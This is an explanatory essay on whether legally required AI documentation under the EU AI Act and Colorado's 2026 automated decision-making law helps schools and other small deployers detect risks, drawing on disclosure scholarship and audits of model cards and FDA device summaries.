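# Does mandatory AI documentation help schools and other small deployers detect risks?

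## Which documents developers must give deployers, and what schools are expected to do with them

Mandatory AI documentation is written information that the developer of an AI system must by law give to the organisations that use it. It usually covers what the system is for, how well it performed in tests and where it tends to fail. The European Union's AI Act requires such documentation, a similar duty takes effect in Colorado on 1 January 2027, and US federal rules imposed one on makers of hospital record software in 2025. The idea is that an organisation that knows a system's limits can notice when the system goes wrong for its own pupils or patients, and can then restrict it, correct it or stop using it. Schools are a hard test of this idea because many are small and buy their software ready-made.

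A secondary school with more applicants than places might buy one tool that ranks the applicants and another, from the same company, that flags pupils at risk of dropping out. The company built both on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, which it licenses from a big AI laboratory. The company that sells the tools is the *developer* and the school is the *deployer*. EU law calls the developer the provider. Under the legal definitions in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*, a company that pays someone else to build a system and sells it under its own name is also a provider. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority for more than private purposes. The definition expressly includes public authorities, so a state school in the EU is a deployer.

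A *model card* is a short, structured summary of a model's intended use, training data, test results and limits. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), chiefly so that developers would report results separately for different groups of people. EU law requires high-risk AI systems to come with *instructions for use*, which are written for the deployer. These describe the product the school bought, while a model card describes a model that may be used in many products. Neither the EU's rules for high-risk systems nor Colorado's statute requires a model card by that name, though a developer could reuse much of one in the documents they do require.

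### What the EU requires developers to hand over

The AI Act's documentation duties start with companies that make general-purpose models, meaning models that can serve many different tasks. Under Article 53, such a company must write technical documentation for regulators and publish a summary of its training data, which a school can look up. It must also provide information about the model, including what it can and cannot do, to businesses that build their own systems on it. The company that made the ranking tool receives this information, but the school normally doesn't unless it builds a system itself.

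What the school does receive depends on whether its tool is "high-risk". Annex III of the Act lists the uses that count, and for education it names four:

- deciding on admission, or assigning people to schools and courses
- evaluating learning outcomes, including where the results steer a pupil's learning
- assessing what level of education a person should receive or can get access to
- monitoring pupils for cheating during tests

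The applicant-ranking tool clearly falls under the first. The drop-out tool is harder to classify because Annex III does not mention drop-out prediction. It is high-risk if it works by evaluating learning outcomes or helps decide which level of education a pupil gets. Its developer, who makes the initial judgement, could argue that software that only lists pupils for a tutor to phone does neither. A school that asks an ordinary chatbot to rank its applicants is in a worse position. The chatbot's developer never offered it for admissions and so owes no instructions for that use, and under Article 25 the school itself can count as the provider of a high-risk system.

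For the ranking tool, though, the developer must supply instructions for use. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 13*, these have to be "concise, complete, correct and clear" and comprehensible to deployers. They must contain at least the following:

- the provider's identity and contact details
- the system's intended purpose
- the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the developer tested and that the deployer can expect, with the metrics for accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change these levels
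- known or foreseeable circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, in which the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights
- when appropriate, performance for specific groups of people, and information about the input, training and test data
- where applicable, information that helps the deployer explain and interpret the output
- changes to the system that the provider had already planned at the initial conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements
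- the measures for human oversight
- hardware needs, expected lifetime, maintenance and software updates
- where relevant, how to collect, store and read the system's logs

A school that received everything on this list would know far more about its admissions software than most software buyers know about theirs. The most important entries for finding a risk are accuracy and performance by group, but developers must provide group results only "when appropriate". The accuracy figures come from the developer's own tests on whatever applicants it had data about, and Article 13 does not require it to test the tool on the school's own applicants.

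A made-up example shows what the school has to add for itself. Suppose the developer treats the drop-out tool as high-risk too, and reports that it flags 80 per cent of the pupils who later leave and wrongly flags 10 per cent of those who stay. In a school of 600 where 5 per cent leave, the tool flags 24 of the 30 leavers and 57 of the 570 pupils who stay, so about seven flags in ten are false. In a school of the same size where 20 per cent leave, it flags 96 leavers and 48 stayers, so only one flag in three is false. The developer's figures are correct in both schools, but someone on the staff has to combine them with the local drop-out rate to know how far to trust a flag.

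### What a European school must do with the instructions

Article 26 requires the school to use the system according to the developer's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the school controls the input data, it must make sure they are relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose. It must also monitor the system according to the instructions. If it has reason to think that the system, even when used as instructed, creates a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the developer and the national market surveillance authority, the regulator that polices products under the Act. It must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months if it controls them, and tell applicants that a high-risk system is helping to decide about them.

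Article 27 adds an assessment before first use. It applies to public bodies and to private organisations that provide public services, so it reaches state schools and probably many private ones. The school has to describe:

- the process in which it will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect
- the specific harms those people could suffer
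- how human oversight will work
- what the school will do if a harm occurs, including how people can complain

The school must take the developer's Article 13 information into account when it assesses harms, and follow the instructions for use when it describes oversight. It then reports the results to the market surveillance authority. The Commission's AI Office has to provide a template questionnaire, and in similar cases a school may rely on an earlier assessment, including one that the developer carried out. Using the developer's assessment saves a small school a great deal of work, but the school can then report the developer's view of the risks without anyone there having formed their own.

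None of these duties binds schools yet. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, they now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, which include educational ones, and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems under Annex I, which concerns AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. No school has therefore had to work from Article 13 instructions, so any evidence on whether such documents help has to come from other documents and settings.

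### What Colorado requires

Colorado's law takes effect sooner and requires less. Governor Jared Polis signed *Senate Bill 26-189* on 14 May 2026. It concerns "automated decision-making technology", meaning software that processes personal data to produce a score, ranking, recommendation or similar output for use in decisions about individuals. The duties apply when that output "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning that it is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome. The Act covers seven areas, including "an education enrollment or an education opportunity".

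The Act plainly covers a tool that ranks applicants. The drop-out tool is again a borderline case, because the Act excludes classroom personalisation, as well as routine student support that does not materially influence a consequential decision. The Act probably covers a flag that deprives a pupil of a place on a course, but it does not seem to cover one that prompts a call home. The Act does not define "education opportunity".

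From 1 January 2027 the developer of a covered system must make five things available to each deployer, in a form that is "reasonably understandable" to it:

1. a general statement of the intended uses and of known harmful or inappropriate uses
2. the categories of data used in training, as far as the developer knows them
3. known limitations, including known risks and circumstances in which nobody should use the system
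4. instructions for appropriate use, for monitoring and, where applicable, for human review
5. the information that the deployer needs for its own notices to the people affected

Unlike Article 13, this list does not include accuracy or performance by group. A developer could comply and still leave the school unable to do even the simple drop-out calculation above. The developer also has to document only the uses for which it marketed, configured, sold or licensed the system. If a school bought the drop-out tool as a student-support product and later used it to allocate course places, the developer would not have to document the new use.

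Colorado is more explicit about updates than Article 13, which requires only information about maintenance and changes planned in advance. A Colorado developer must notify deployers "within a reasonable time" of any material update. This means a new version, setting or revised document that the developer knows, or should know, is likely to change the system's outputs or performance in a way that matters for its intended use. The developer must also report changes to the system's limitations and to the measures against its risks. Public release notes are enough if the developer tells each deployer directly that they exist. This right is useful for software that can change many times during a school year, although the notice may be just an email with a link to a changelog.

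The school's own duties mostly concern the people it makes decisions about. It must disclose that it uses the system, and within 30 days of an adverse decision it must explain in plain language what part the system played. A rejected applicant can then ask to correct wrong data and to have a person review the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have training and the authority to overrule the system, and must not simply default to its output. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the system's intended use, its material limitations and the main factors behind the result, and much of that information can only come from the developer. So the law calls for a close reading of the developer's document after an applicant has been rejected and has asked for a review.

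The law that the 2026 Act replaced would have required more at an earlier stage. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Colorado 2024 SB205 Enrolled* (2024), a developer had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, and supplying the required documentation helped it show that it had done so. The 2026 Act keeps a documentation duty but drops the duty of care. It also drops the earlier law's extensive requirements for risk management and impact assessments, according to a law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). Those requirements never took effect, so their effectiveness is unknown. But an impact assessment gives a school an occasion to review the developer's document before using the system on any applicants, and Colorado no longer requires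 that assessment.

Colorado's duties apply to organisations of any size, including nonprofits, so a private school with a dozen teachers would have the same obligations as a university. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, a column for a privacy professionals' association, contrasts this with California, whose rules on automated decisions also start on 1 January 2027 but exempt businesses below certain thresholds of revenue and data.

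### Public schools, unfinished rules and a lawsuit

It is not entirely clear whether a *public* school in Colorado counts as a deployer, which matters because developers owe the documents only to deployers. The Act defines a deployer as "a person doing business in Colorado" that deploys a covered system, which is an odd description of a school district, and it never names public schools. But two of its provisions make sense mainly if public schools are included. Both let deployers subject to FERPA, the federal law on student records, use their existing FERPA procedures for notices, corrections and reviews, and one refers to "any applicable district complaint or appeal process". Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, also describes these provisions as accommodations for educational institutions under FERPA. The better reading is that public schools are deployers, but this is an inference.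 The FERPA provisions do not reduce what a developer must hand over.

The state attorney general is still writing the detailed rules. The Act requires him to adopt rules on notices and consumer rights by 1 January 2027 and lets him add others. His office published a first draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (Colorado Department of Law, 2026), on 11 August 2026. Ogletree Deakins (2026) reports that the office asked for views on whether the rules should specify what developers disclose about known limitations. The draft would make the documents more useful. Developers would have to write them so that deployers gain "a meaningful understanding and accurate expectations" of the limits and risks, list the types of decision for which the system is unsuitable, and cite the legal ground for withholding anything. The draft uses "must"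 for these duties, but says only that developers "should" explain how to monitor the system and how to find the main factors behind a particular output. It adds no duty to report accuracy.

The same draft addresses the gap that Article 53 leaves in Europe. If a company builds another developer's covered technology into its own product, it would have to obtain the original developer's documentation and pass it on, at least when the customer configures the product further before using it. The department gives the example of an application built on another company's language model. A school might still receive little information about the underlying model, because the Act does not count a component's maker as a developer if someone else built the component into a decision-making system without the maker's knowledge.

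These details may change. The department issued a revised draft on 6 October and held a public hearing on 26 October. EPIC, a privacy group that had called for stronger rules with two other consumer organisations, testified at the hearing. Business groups wanted more leniency. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that the final rules would arrive only shortly before the start date, and asked for at least twelve months to comply. The department had said only that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" in the early period, which is unlikely to cover a developer that sends a school a thin document in January 2027.

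A lawsuit may postpone enforcement further. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in federal court to block the 2024 law, and the US Justice Department joined the case. In April 2026, a magistrate judge barred the state from investigating or penalising violations that occur up to 14 days after the court decides xAI's upcoming request for an injunction (Bloomberg Government, *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*, 2026). The order, which Davis Wright Tremaine quotes, also covers any replacement passed in the same legislative session, including the 2026 Act.

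Lawyers disagree about when xAI has to make that request. Davis Wright Tremaine put the deadline at 11 June 2026, counting 28 days from the new legislation. Baker McKenzie describe a pause that lasts until the attorney general has issued his rules and the court has ruled on the injunction. The order of the US District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) sets the deadline at 28 days after "final adoption of rulemaking" under the old law or its replacement, which fits the second reading better. If that reading is right and the order still stands, nobody will be able to enforce the documentation duty for some time after the Act takes effect on 1 January, because only the attorney general has that power. Even afterwards, his resources will be modest. For the first year, the legislature gave his department $46,190 and assumed the work would need 0.4 of a full-time post.

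Lawmakers in both places assumed that someone at the school would read the document and be able to act on it. The Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026) says the aim is to ensure that deployers "receive sufficient information to use and evaluate" the technology appropriately, and Article 13 is likewise meant to enable deployers to interpret a system's output. Neither requires the developer to check whether the school understood what it received. European schools will at least have to follow the instructions and put a competent person in charge. A Colorado school could legally leave the page on known limitations unread, at least until a rejected applicant asks for a review.

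## The arguments for and against relying on documentation

A developer's document protects pupils only if several things happen in order. Suppose the drop-out tool works badly for pupils who joined the school mid-year, because it has only a few months of their attendance records. The developer has to describe this fault in the document. The document then has to reach the person who decides how staff use the tool, say the deputy head, and not just whoever ordered it. She has to read the passage, understand it and see that it applies to her own school, where perhaps a fifth of the pupils arrive mid-year. Finally, she needs the power to act, for example by telling tutors to ignore the tool for those pupils or making the company fix it.

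### How the steps multiply

The probabilities in this table are invented. Each is the chance that a step succeeds once all the earlier steps have succeeded.

| Step | Chance of success | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| The developer describes the fault | 0.5 | 50% |
| The document reaches the person who decides | 0.8 | 40% |
| That person opens it | 0.3 | 12% |
| That person understands it and links it to local use | 0.4 | 4.8% |
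| The school has the power to act | 0.5 | 2.4% |

With these odds, the school catches the fault about one time in 42, or 2.4 per cent of the time, although no single step looks hopeless. An awareness campaign that doubled the share of deputy heads who open the document would be a remarkable success, but it would raise the figure only to 4.8 per cent. If all of them opened it, the figure would be 8 per cent. To catch even 59 per cent of such faults, the school would need every step to succeed nine times in ten.

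The odds improve a great deal if schools work together. Suppose 50 schools use the same tool, read the document independently and share what they find. If the developer has described the fault, each school has a 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 4.8 per cent, chance of completing the remaining four steps. (This matches the figure for doubled reading only by coincidence.) The chance that all 50 fail is 0.952 to the power of 50, or about 9 per cent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 91 per cent. But the developer describes the fault only half the time, so the overall chance is about 46 per cent. Adding more schools can bring this closer to 50 per cent but not above it, because schools cannot learn about a fault from a document that omits it.

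The rise from 2.4 to 46 per cent is a strong argument for shared vetting, but it depends on the schools failing independently. Suppose half of all descriptions are so obscure that no school understands them, and 80 per cent of readers understand the other half. The average reader does as well as before, but the 50 schools together now catch a described fault only about half the time, and the overall chance drops to about 25 per cent. Even with sharing, a school that hears about the fault from a neighbour still needs the power to act on it.

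### The sceptics' case

The best-known critics of mandated disclosure, a legal duty to inform people so that they make better decisions, are the American law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010), published in a law review in 2011 and expanded into a book in 2014, they found several hundred disclosure statutes in just three US states and surveyed the research on whether such rules work. They argue that the rules fail because disclosure helps only if lawmakers, disclosers and recipients all do their jobs well, and each job is difficult.

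Critics of mandatory disclosure argue that lawmakers choose it too readily and then ask for too much. A disclosure rule costs the government almost nothing and provokes little opposition. The US Senate passed the Truth in Lending Act of 1968 by 92 votes to zero. After each new scandal, lawmakers add items to the list, and they rarely remove any. They also have no good way to decide how much to require, since a short list may omit a fact the reader needs and a long one may discourage people from reading it at all. Article 13 of the EU AI Act already requires about ten kinds of content, and no scandal involving a European school has yet given legislators a reason to add more.

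Accurate disclosure is hard even for honest organizations. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's main example is the Clery Act, which requires about 6,600 US colleges to publish crime statistics every year. Colleges have to count aggravated assaults by victim but robberies by incident, so a robber who holds up five people at once adds only one to the total. One expert who audits the reports said she had never found a campus that complied completely. The reports give total crimes rather than rates, so a reader can't fairly compare a large campus with a small one. And a college that encourages students to report crimes will record more of them and look more dangerous. AI developers have a similar incentive not to look for problems. A company that tests its drop-out tool on twelve groups of pupils will probably find more weaknesses than one that tests it on two, and its documentation will look worse.

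Sceptics argue that recipients mostly want advice, rather than information to study before making a complex decision. When they do read the information, they interpret it through what they already know, which may mislead them. In one study that Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite, people choosing a health plan took high rates of hospital treatment for pneumonia as a sign of generous cover, when the cause was a failure to vaccinate. A teacher could make a similar mistake with the drop-out tool. If she is told that it wrongly flags 10 per cent of the pupils who stay, she might conclude that nine flags in ten are right, but in a school where few pupils drop out, most flags can be wrong.

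Their most original point is what they call the *accumulation problem*. Lawmakers consider each disclosure separately, but all disclosures compete for the same reader's time. They illustrate this with an invented man who reads every notice he meets in a day, from the warnings on his vitamins to the rules of his daughter's soccer league, and misses more than half of a football game as a result. Better writing doesn't solve this problem, because even excellent documents can take more time to read than anyone has. If a hypothetical small school used 30 software products, each with a twelve-page document that changed twice a year, someone would have 720 pages to read annually. Each new documentation law makes it a little less likely that anyone opens the documents required by earlier ones.

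Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that disclosure can also do harm. Lawmakers who require it may feel they have dealt with the problem and avoid the harder work of regulating the product. Disclosure also tends to help those who need help least, because educated and well-off people are better at using information. Among schools, this would favour a large district with a data analyst over a village school.

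In 2010, Ben-Shahar and Schneider accepted that very simple information can work, such as the hygiene grades that Los Angeles restaurants display in their windows, and that people who make the same decision regularly become good at it. As alternatives to disclosure, they suggested ratings, expert advice, sensible defaults and sometimes outright bans. Ben-Shahar (2014) was blunter in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, a summary of the book, writing that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2015) argues that policymakers should work out which problems need real regulation and what kind would help.

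Ryan Bubb, a law professor at New York University, thinks the blunter version goes too far. In *TMI?* (Bubb, 2015), his review of the book, he accepts that what the book calls "full disclosure", which tries to equip people to reason carefully through a complicated choice, has a poor record. But he rejects a general presumption against disclosure and wants researchers to test which disclosures work. That seems right, since failures in mortgage lending and medical consent don't show how a school will use a document about its own software. Still, Article 13 instructions are full disclosure in this sense, so even Bubb's moderate criticism gives some reason to doubt them.

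### What defenders of disclosure reply

*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) is the classic account of how disclosure succeeds. *Disclosure* (Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman, 2014), a review of the economics and psychology of disclosure rules, summarises the account as one in which recipients change their behaviour and so push disclosers to improve. Fung, Graham and Weil argue that this happens when the information becomes part of routines that both sides already follow. Restaurant grades fit this well. Diners see the grade at the door while they are choosing where to eat, and the owner notices if fewer come in.

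The drop-out tool fits it badly. Its document arrives with the purchase or an update, but tutors decide whom to phone during their daily work, with only the list of flags on the screen. If the school stops trusting the flags for some pupils without telling the developer, the developer may never find out. The document is probably most likely to help when the contract is up for renewal, because the school then has a reason to compare products and the developer has an incentive to listen.

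In *Against Notice Skepticism in Privacy (and Elsewhere)* (Calo, 2012), Ryan Calo, a privacy scholar then at Stanford, accepts most of the sceptics' facts, including that few people read privacy policies and fewer understand them. He objects that critics have mostly examined notices made of text, tables and symbols. He proposes what he calls "visceral" notice, which informs people through their experience of a product. For example, a phone camera's shutter sound tells bystanders that someone is taking a picture, without requiring them to read anything. The timing of a notice also matters. In a summary of the same argument for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2011), Calo suggested warning people when an email is about to turn 180 days old, after which US authorities could obtain it with only a subpoena.

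A drop-out tool could do something similar by putting a note beside the name of every pupil with less than a year of records. The tutor would see the limitation where it applied, without anyone having to pass on a document, open it or work out which pupils it concerned. But this is an argument for a different kind of disclosure from the written instructions the EU and Colorado require. Calo says visceral notice needs more study, and he presents it as a reason not to give up on notice yet.

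He also argues that the alternatives are poor. Strict rules about what companies may do can block useful services, and a regulator with a small budget can check whether a company has described its practices accurately more easily than it can judge every business model. Colorado's attorney general certainly has a small budget. *Notice After Notice-and-Consent*, another defence of privacy notices, adds that it would be unwise to give up existing tools for better ones that may never arrive.

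When Colorado replaced its 2024 law, it kept the documentation duty but dropped other protections. A defender of the duty can say that without it, deployers would have been left with even less protection. Ben-Shahar and Schneider could reply that the duty made the other protections easier to drop. The order of events doesn't show who is right.

One argument for documentation avoids most of the sceptics' objections because it doesn't depend on schools reading anything. Loewenstein and colleagues, who describe themselves as strong proponents of disclosure, point out that producers sometimes improve their products when they have to disclose information, even though buyers largely ignore it. This seems to have happened with calorie and energy labels. They call this the *telltale heart effect*, after Poe's story of a murderer who confesses because he imagines that the police can hear his victim's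 heart. Producers may similarly overestimate how closely anyone is looking, or feel guilty about what they have to reveal. Loewenstein and colleagues wonder whether the effect will last once producers realise how few people pay attention.

To report the drop-out tool's accuracy, the company would first have to measure it. If the results for mid-year arrivals were embarrassing, the company might fix the tool rather than publish them. Pupils would then benefit even if nobody at their school had opened the document.

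*Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (2024), by Amy Winecoff and Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit, reviews 37 proposed documentation formats and 22 empirical papers. One hope in this literature is that developers who have to justify their choices in writing will make them more carefully, but Winecoff and Bogen found little evidence directly linking documentation to better outcomes. They also report that developers short of time sometimes copy text from other systems' documentation or leave questions unanswered. A company that does this won't learn anything about its product from filling in the document.

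The effect therefore depends largely on what the law makes developers find out. Article 13 of the EU AI Act forces them to do some testing. Under Colorado's law, a company that has never checked how its tool performs for mid-year arrivals has no *known* limitation to report, and may have a reason not to check. The audience also matters, since calorie labels are public while a developer may send its AI documentation only to customers. The effect is likely to be stronger under the EU's rules than under Colorado's, and stronger still if developers publish their documents.

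### Are schools better readers than consumers?

Ben-Shahar and Schneider wrote mainly about borrowers, patients, shoppers and criminal suspects, who often face an unfamiliar decision alone. Their case is weaker for a school, which is an organisation that may have a purchasing officer and access to a lawyer, and which deals with the same suppliers year after year. One person can read the document on behalf of 600 pupils, so an hour of reading is worth far more than it is to a shopper making a single purchase. European schools will also have a legal duty to follow the instructions, whereas nobody is required to read the leaflet in a packet of aspirin.

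Careful organisations may also protect others. Some economists argue that a few careful buyers can force a seller to treat everyone better. Ben-Shahar and Schneider doubt this, because sellers can identify the careful buyers and offer only them better terms. Their objection is a good one for contract terms, since a concession to one large school district doesn't help other schools. It is weaker for faults in shared software, because if the developer repairs the drop-out tool for the district, every school that runs the same version benefits.

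But professional buyers don't always weigh information carefully either. Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite a study of large employers choosing staff health plans, in which only about a fifth of the specialists responsible used any system to compare the plans, and 12 per cent decided on a single factor, such as cost. Loewenstein and colleagues cite the legal scholars Davidoff and Hill, who argue that extensive disclosures failed to deter even sophisticated institutional investors from the risky deals that led to the 2008 financial crisis. Other researchers object that case studies like this one can't separate cause from effect. Both examples also concern choices between products, and a large employer or investor might do better at spotting a fault in something it already uses. Even so, the examples give reason not to assume that an organisation will read documentation well just because it employs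 professionals.

Organisations also face a problem that consumers don't. The person who buys a toaster is also the one who reads the manual and uses the toaster. In a school, the business manager may buy the tool, an IT technician may receive the document and a tutor may act on the flags, so staff have to pass the warning on to one another. Winecoff and Bogen report that AI practitioners often skim the documentation and then ask the developers about it. That works inside one company, but it is much harder when the people using a model work somewhere else. A school can phone the company that sold it the drop-out tool, but it probably can't phone the laboratory that developed the language model.

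A lawyer can check whether the developer has supplied everything the law requires, but will not usually know that the school has an unusual number of mid-year arrivals or why this matters to the software. Many small schools have no lawyer or purchasing officer, and a head teacher who chooses admissions software once every five or six years gets little practice at it. The sceptical case therefore still largely applies to small schools, but much less to a large district or a group of schools that employs someone to evaluate software full time.

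### When the document mainly shifts the blame

A warning can also change who has to answer for a failure. Ben-Shahar and Schneider give an example from US contract law, where courts can strike out an oppressive term but usually look for some unfairness in how the parties made the contract, such as a hidden clause. If the company gave the customer a form containing the clause, the clause was not hidden, however harsh it is. Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite a case in which a federal court upheld an arbitration clause partly because the customer had unlimited time to review it.

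AI documentation could have a similar effect. Suppose the instructions for the drop-out tool require staff to check every flag against other evidence. The developer can write that instruction in a minute. In the school of 600 where 5 per cent leave, the tool produces 81 flags, and checking them at 20 minutes each would take 27 hours. If the tutors skip some of the checks, the school breaches its duty under Article 26 to use the system as instructed. The developer can still point to its warning, even if it could have reduced the false flags for all its customers at once.

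Disclosure may even make people feel freer to behave badly, a reaction known as *moral licensing*. Loewenstein and colleagues describe a study that asked people to imagine advising someone on the number of jelly beans in a jar and getting a $50 bonus if that person guessed too high. The participants thought it less unethical to exaggerate the number if the other person knew about the bonus. This was a hypothetical question about a conflict of interest, so it is only weak evidence about software companies. But a developer could easily excuse a fault it has disclosed in the same way, on the grounds that the school knew about it and bought the tool anyway.

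Fear of liability can make the document worse. Ben-Shahar and Schneider point out that disclosers who are unsure what the law requires tend to include everything. Suppose a developer lists every fault it can imagine, which protects it better from liability and raises the chance that the document includes the real fault from 0.5 to 0.9. If the extra length halves both the share of people who open the document and the share of those readers who understand it, the school's chance of catching the fault falls from 2.4 to 1.1 per cent, which leaves pupils worse off.

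Documents can also help hold the developer responsible. If a company writes that its tool finds 80 per cent of future leavers when it found only 60 per cent in the company's own tests, a regulator can act on the false statement, and the school has evidence when it asks for a refund. This works only for claims specific enough to be wrong. A general warning that results may vary between schools can hardly be false, and it protects only the company. Since Colorado doesn't require accuracy figures, a developer there could meet much of its duty with broad warnings that leave the school responsible for whatever goes wrong.

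## What developers put in the documents

The 0.5 chance that a developer describes a fault was an assumption. There is now some evidence about this step, because researchers have recently counted what large numbers of AI documents contain. No documents exist yet under the EU or Colorado rules, so the nearest substitutes are model cards, disclosures by the big AI laboratories and public summaries of AI medical devices.

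A document may not help a school detect risks if it omits the system's limits and test results, gives a figure that is wrong at that school, or describes the underlying model instead of the whole product the school bought. Auditors know most about omissions because an empty field is easy to see, whereas checking a figure requires testing the system again.

### Missing limits and test results

The largest early audit covered Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) found that 32,111 of the 74,970 models on the site on 1 October 2022, or 43 per cent, had a model card. They used software to identify each card's sections by keyword. About 74 per cent of the cards had a section on training, but only 17 per cent had one on limitations and 15 per cent had one on evaluation. About 30 per cent of the limitations sections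 discussed weaknesses in the data and 27 per cent discussed weaknesses in the model, so by this measure no more than a tenth of all cards discussed either.

Cards for popular models were better. Among the 100 most downloaded, 39 per cent had a limitations section and 47 per cent an evaluation section. But the site as a whole shows little sign of improvement since. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined 450,000 cards from July 2024 and found text about risks in only 14 per cent. In 96 per cent of those, the text was identical to that in a core set of 2,672 cards. Some copying is reasonable, because an adapted model inherits many of the original's weaknesses, but a copied warning can't cover anything the adaptation changed.

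A company that sells software to schools would probably build on a popular model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analysed the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had a card, and 75 per cent had what the researchers call safety-specific fields. This figure cannot be compared with the 17 per cent that Liang and colleagues found, because the sample and the measure both differ. Chae and colleagues also counted keywords, and many of the safety sections they read offered only broad disclaimers, such as a warning that the model may generate harmful content, without explaining what the developer had tested or when the model failed. Words about harmful bias, the risk that matters most for ranking applicants, appeared for 183 of the 500 models. Within this group, a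 model's popularity did not predict how thorough its documentation was.

Model cards are most complete on what other engineers want to know. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a smaller audit of 100 Hugging Face cards, found that more than 90 per cent covered the model's architecture and evaluation metrics, but only about 60 per cent covered unsuitable uses. A deputy head needs to know the unsuitable uses and can do very little with the architecture.

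The big laboratories publish much longer documents, and since 2023 researchers have scored these companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they make public. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies. Seven wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public material. Two people scored each answer separately, and the companies could then contest the results. The average score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Tougher scoring may explain part of the drop, since only nine questions stayed the same. But companies also cooperated less. In 2025, 30 per cent of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74 per cent in 2024 (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

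The total score includes matters of little use to a school, such as water consumption and organisation charts. The answers about testing are more relevant. Twelve of the 13 companies published test results on what their model can do, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) both tested their model's risks before release and published the results at release. Three published evidence on whether their safeguards work.

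### Medical devices, where companies face a compulsory review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a summary of the evidence for nearly every AI medical device it allows on the market. These summaries are more comparable to the EU's instructions for use than model cards are, because each describes a finished product with a stated purpose and companies prepare them for a compulsory review. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) records what the summaries contained for 691 devices that the FDA cleared between 1995 and July 2023.

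| Information | Share of summaries without it |
|---|---|
| Design of the study | 46.7% |
| Number of people or cases in the study | 53.3% |
| Sensitivity (share of true cases that the device finds) | 76.0% |
| Number of places where the company tested the device | 81.6% |
| Performance for separate groups, such as men and women | 91.3% |
| Demographic make-up of the people in the study | 95.5% |

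A hospital reading a typical American summary could not tell whether the company had tested the device on patients like its own. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found a similar problem in Japan, where none of the performance studies for the 20 products it covered came with complete information on patients' sex, age and ethnicity or nationality.

Reporting has improved in some respects. Lin and colleagues found results for separate groups in 2.5 per cent of summaries for devices cleared before 2021 and in 19.3 per cent of later ones, although the share with a safety assessment fell from 37 to 13 per cent. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports on 1,227 summaries from 1995 to July 2025, read by a language model after a sample of its answers had been checked against human readers.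 The share of summaries that mentioned testing at more than one site rose from 20 per cent to over half. The share with prospective tests, which follow new patients instead of reusing old records, stayed at about 10 per cent.

Missing information may itself be a weak sign of risk. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that companies had recalled 2.6 per cent of devices with a reported clinical study, 7.8 per cent of those without one and 7.2 per cent of those whose records did not indicate whether there was one. But there were only 43 recalls among the 903 devices, and devices that include hardware were far more likely to be recalled than software alone. After adjustment for such differences, the link between missing information and recalls was weak enough to be due to chance.

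These audits may make medical documentation look worse than it is. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* points out that the public records contain less than the file FDA reviewers see, and that a hospital can ask the manufacturer for more. The FDA's list also counts each new clearance of the same product separately. By October 2026 it had 1,614 entries but only about 1,195 distinct devices, according to *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, so a company that writes thin summaries for many versions has a large effect on the totals. However, much of the AI in hospitals never goes through FDA review, as Michael Craige, a company founder, notes in The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI*, so the audits cover the more closely regulated part of the market.

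Even a complete summary usually leaves out whether the tool makes anyone better off. The main result of a 2026 census is also its title, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. For the drop-out tool, the equivalent would be evidence that fewer pupils leave when a school uses it, which neither Article 13 nor Colorado's law requires.

### Claims that later testing does not bear out

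An audit that counts completed fields will count a field even if the number in it is wrong. Chae and colleagues cite earlier research on people who reused published models, which found a significant gap between the performance developers claimed and what the models achieved in independent use. In the best-known medical case, a sepsis-prediction model from the health records company Epic did much worse in an outside test than Epic had reported.

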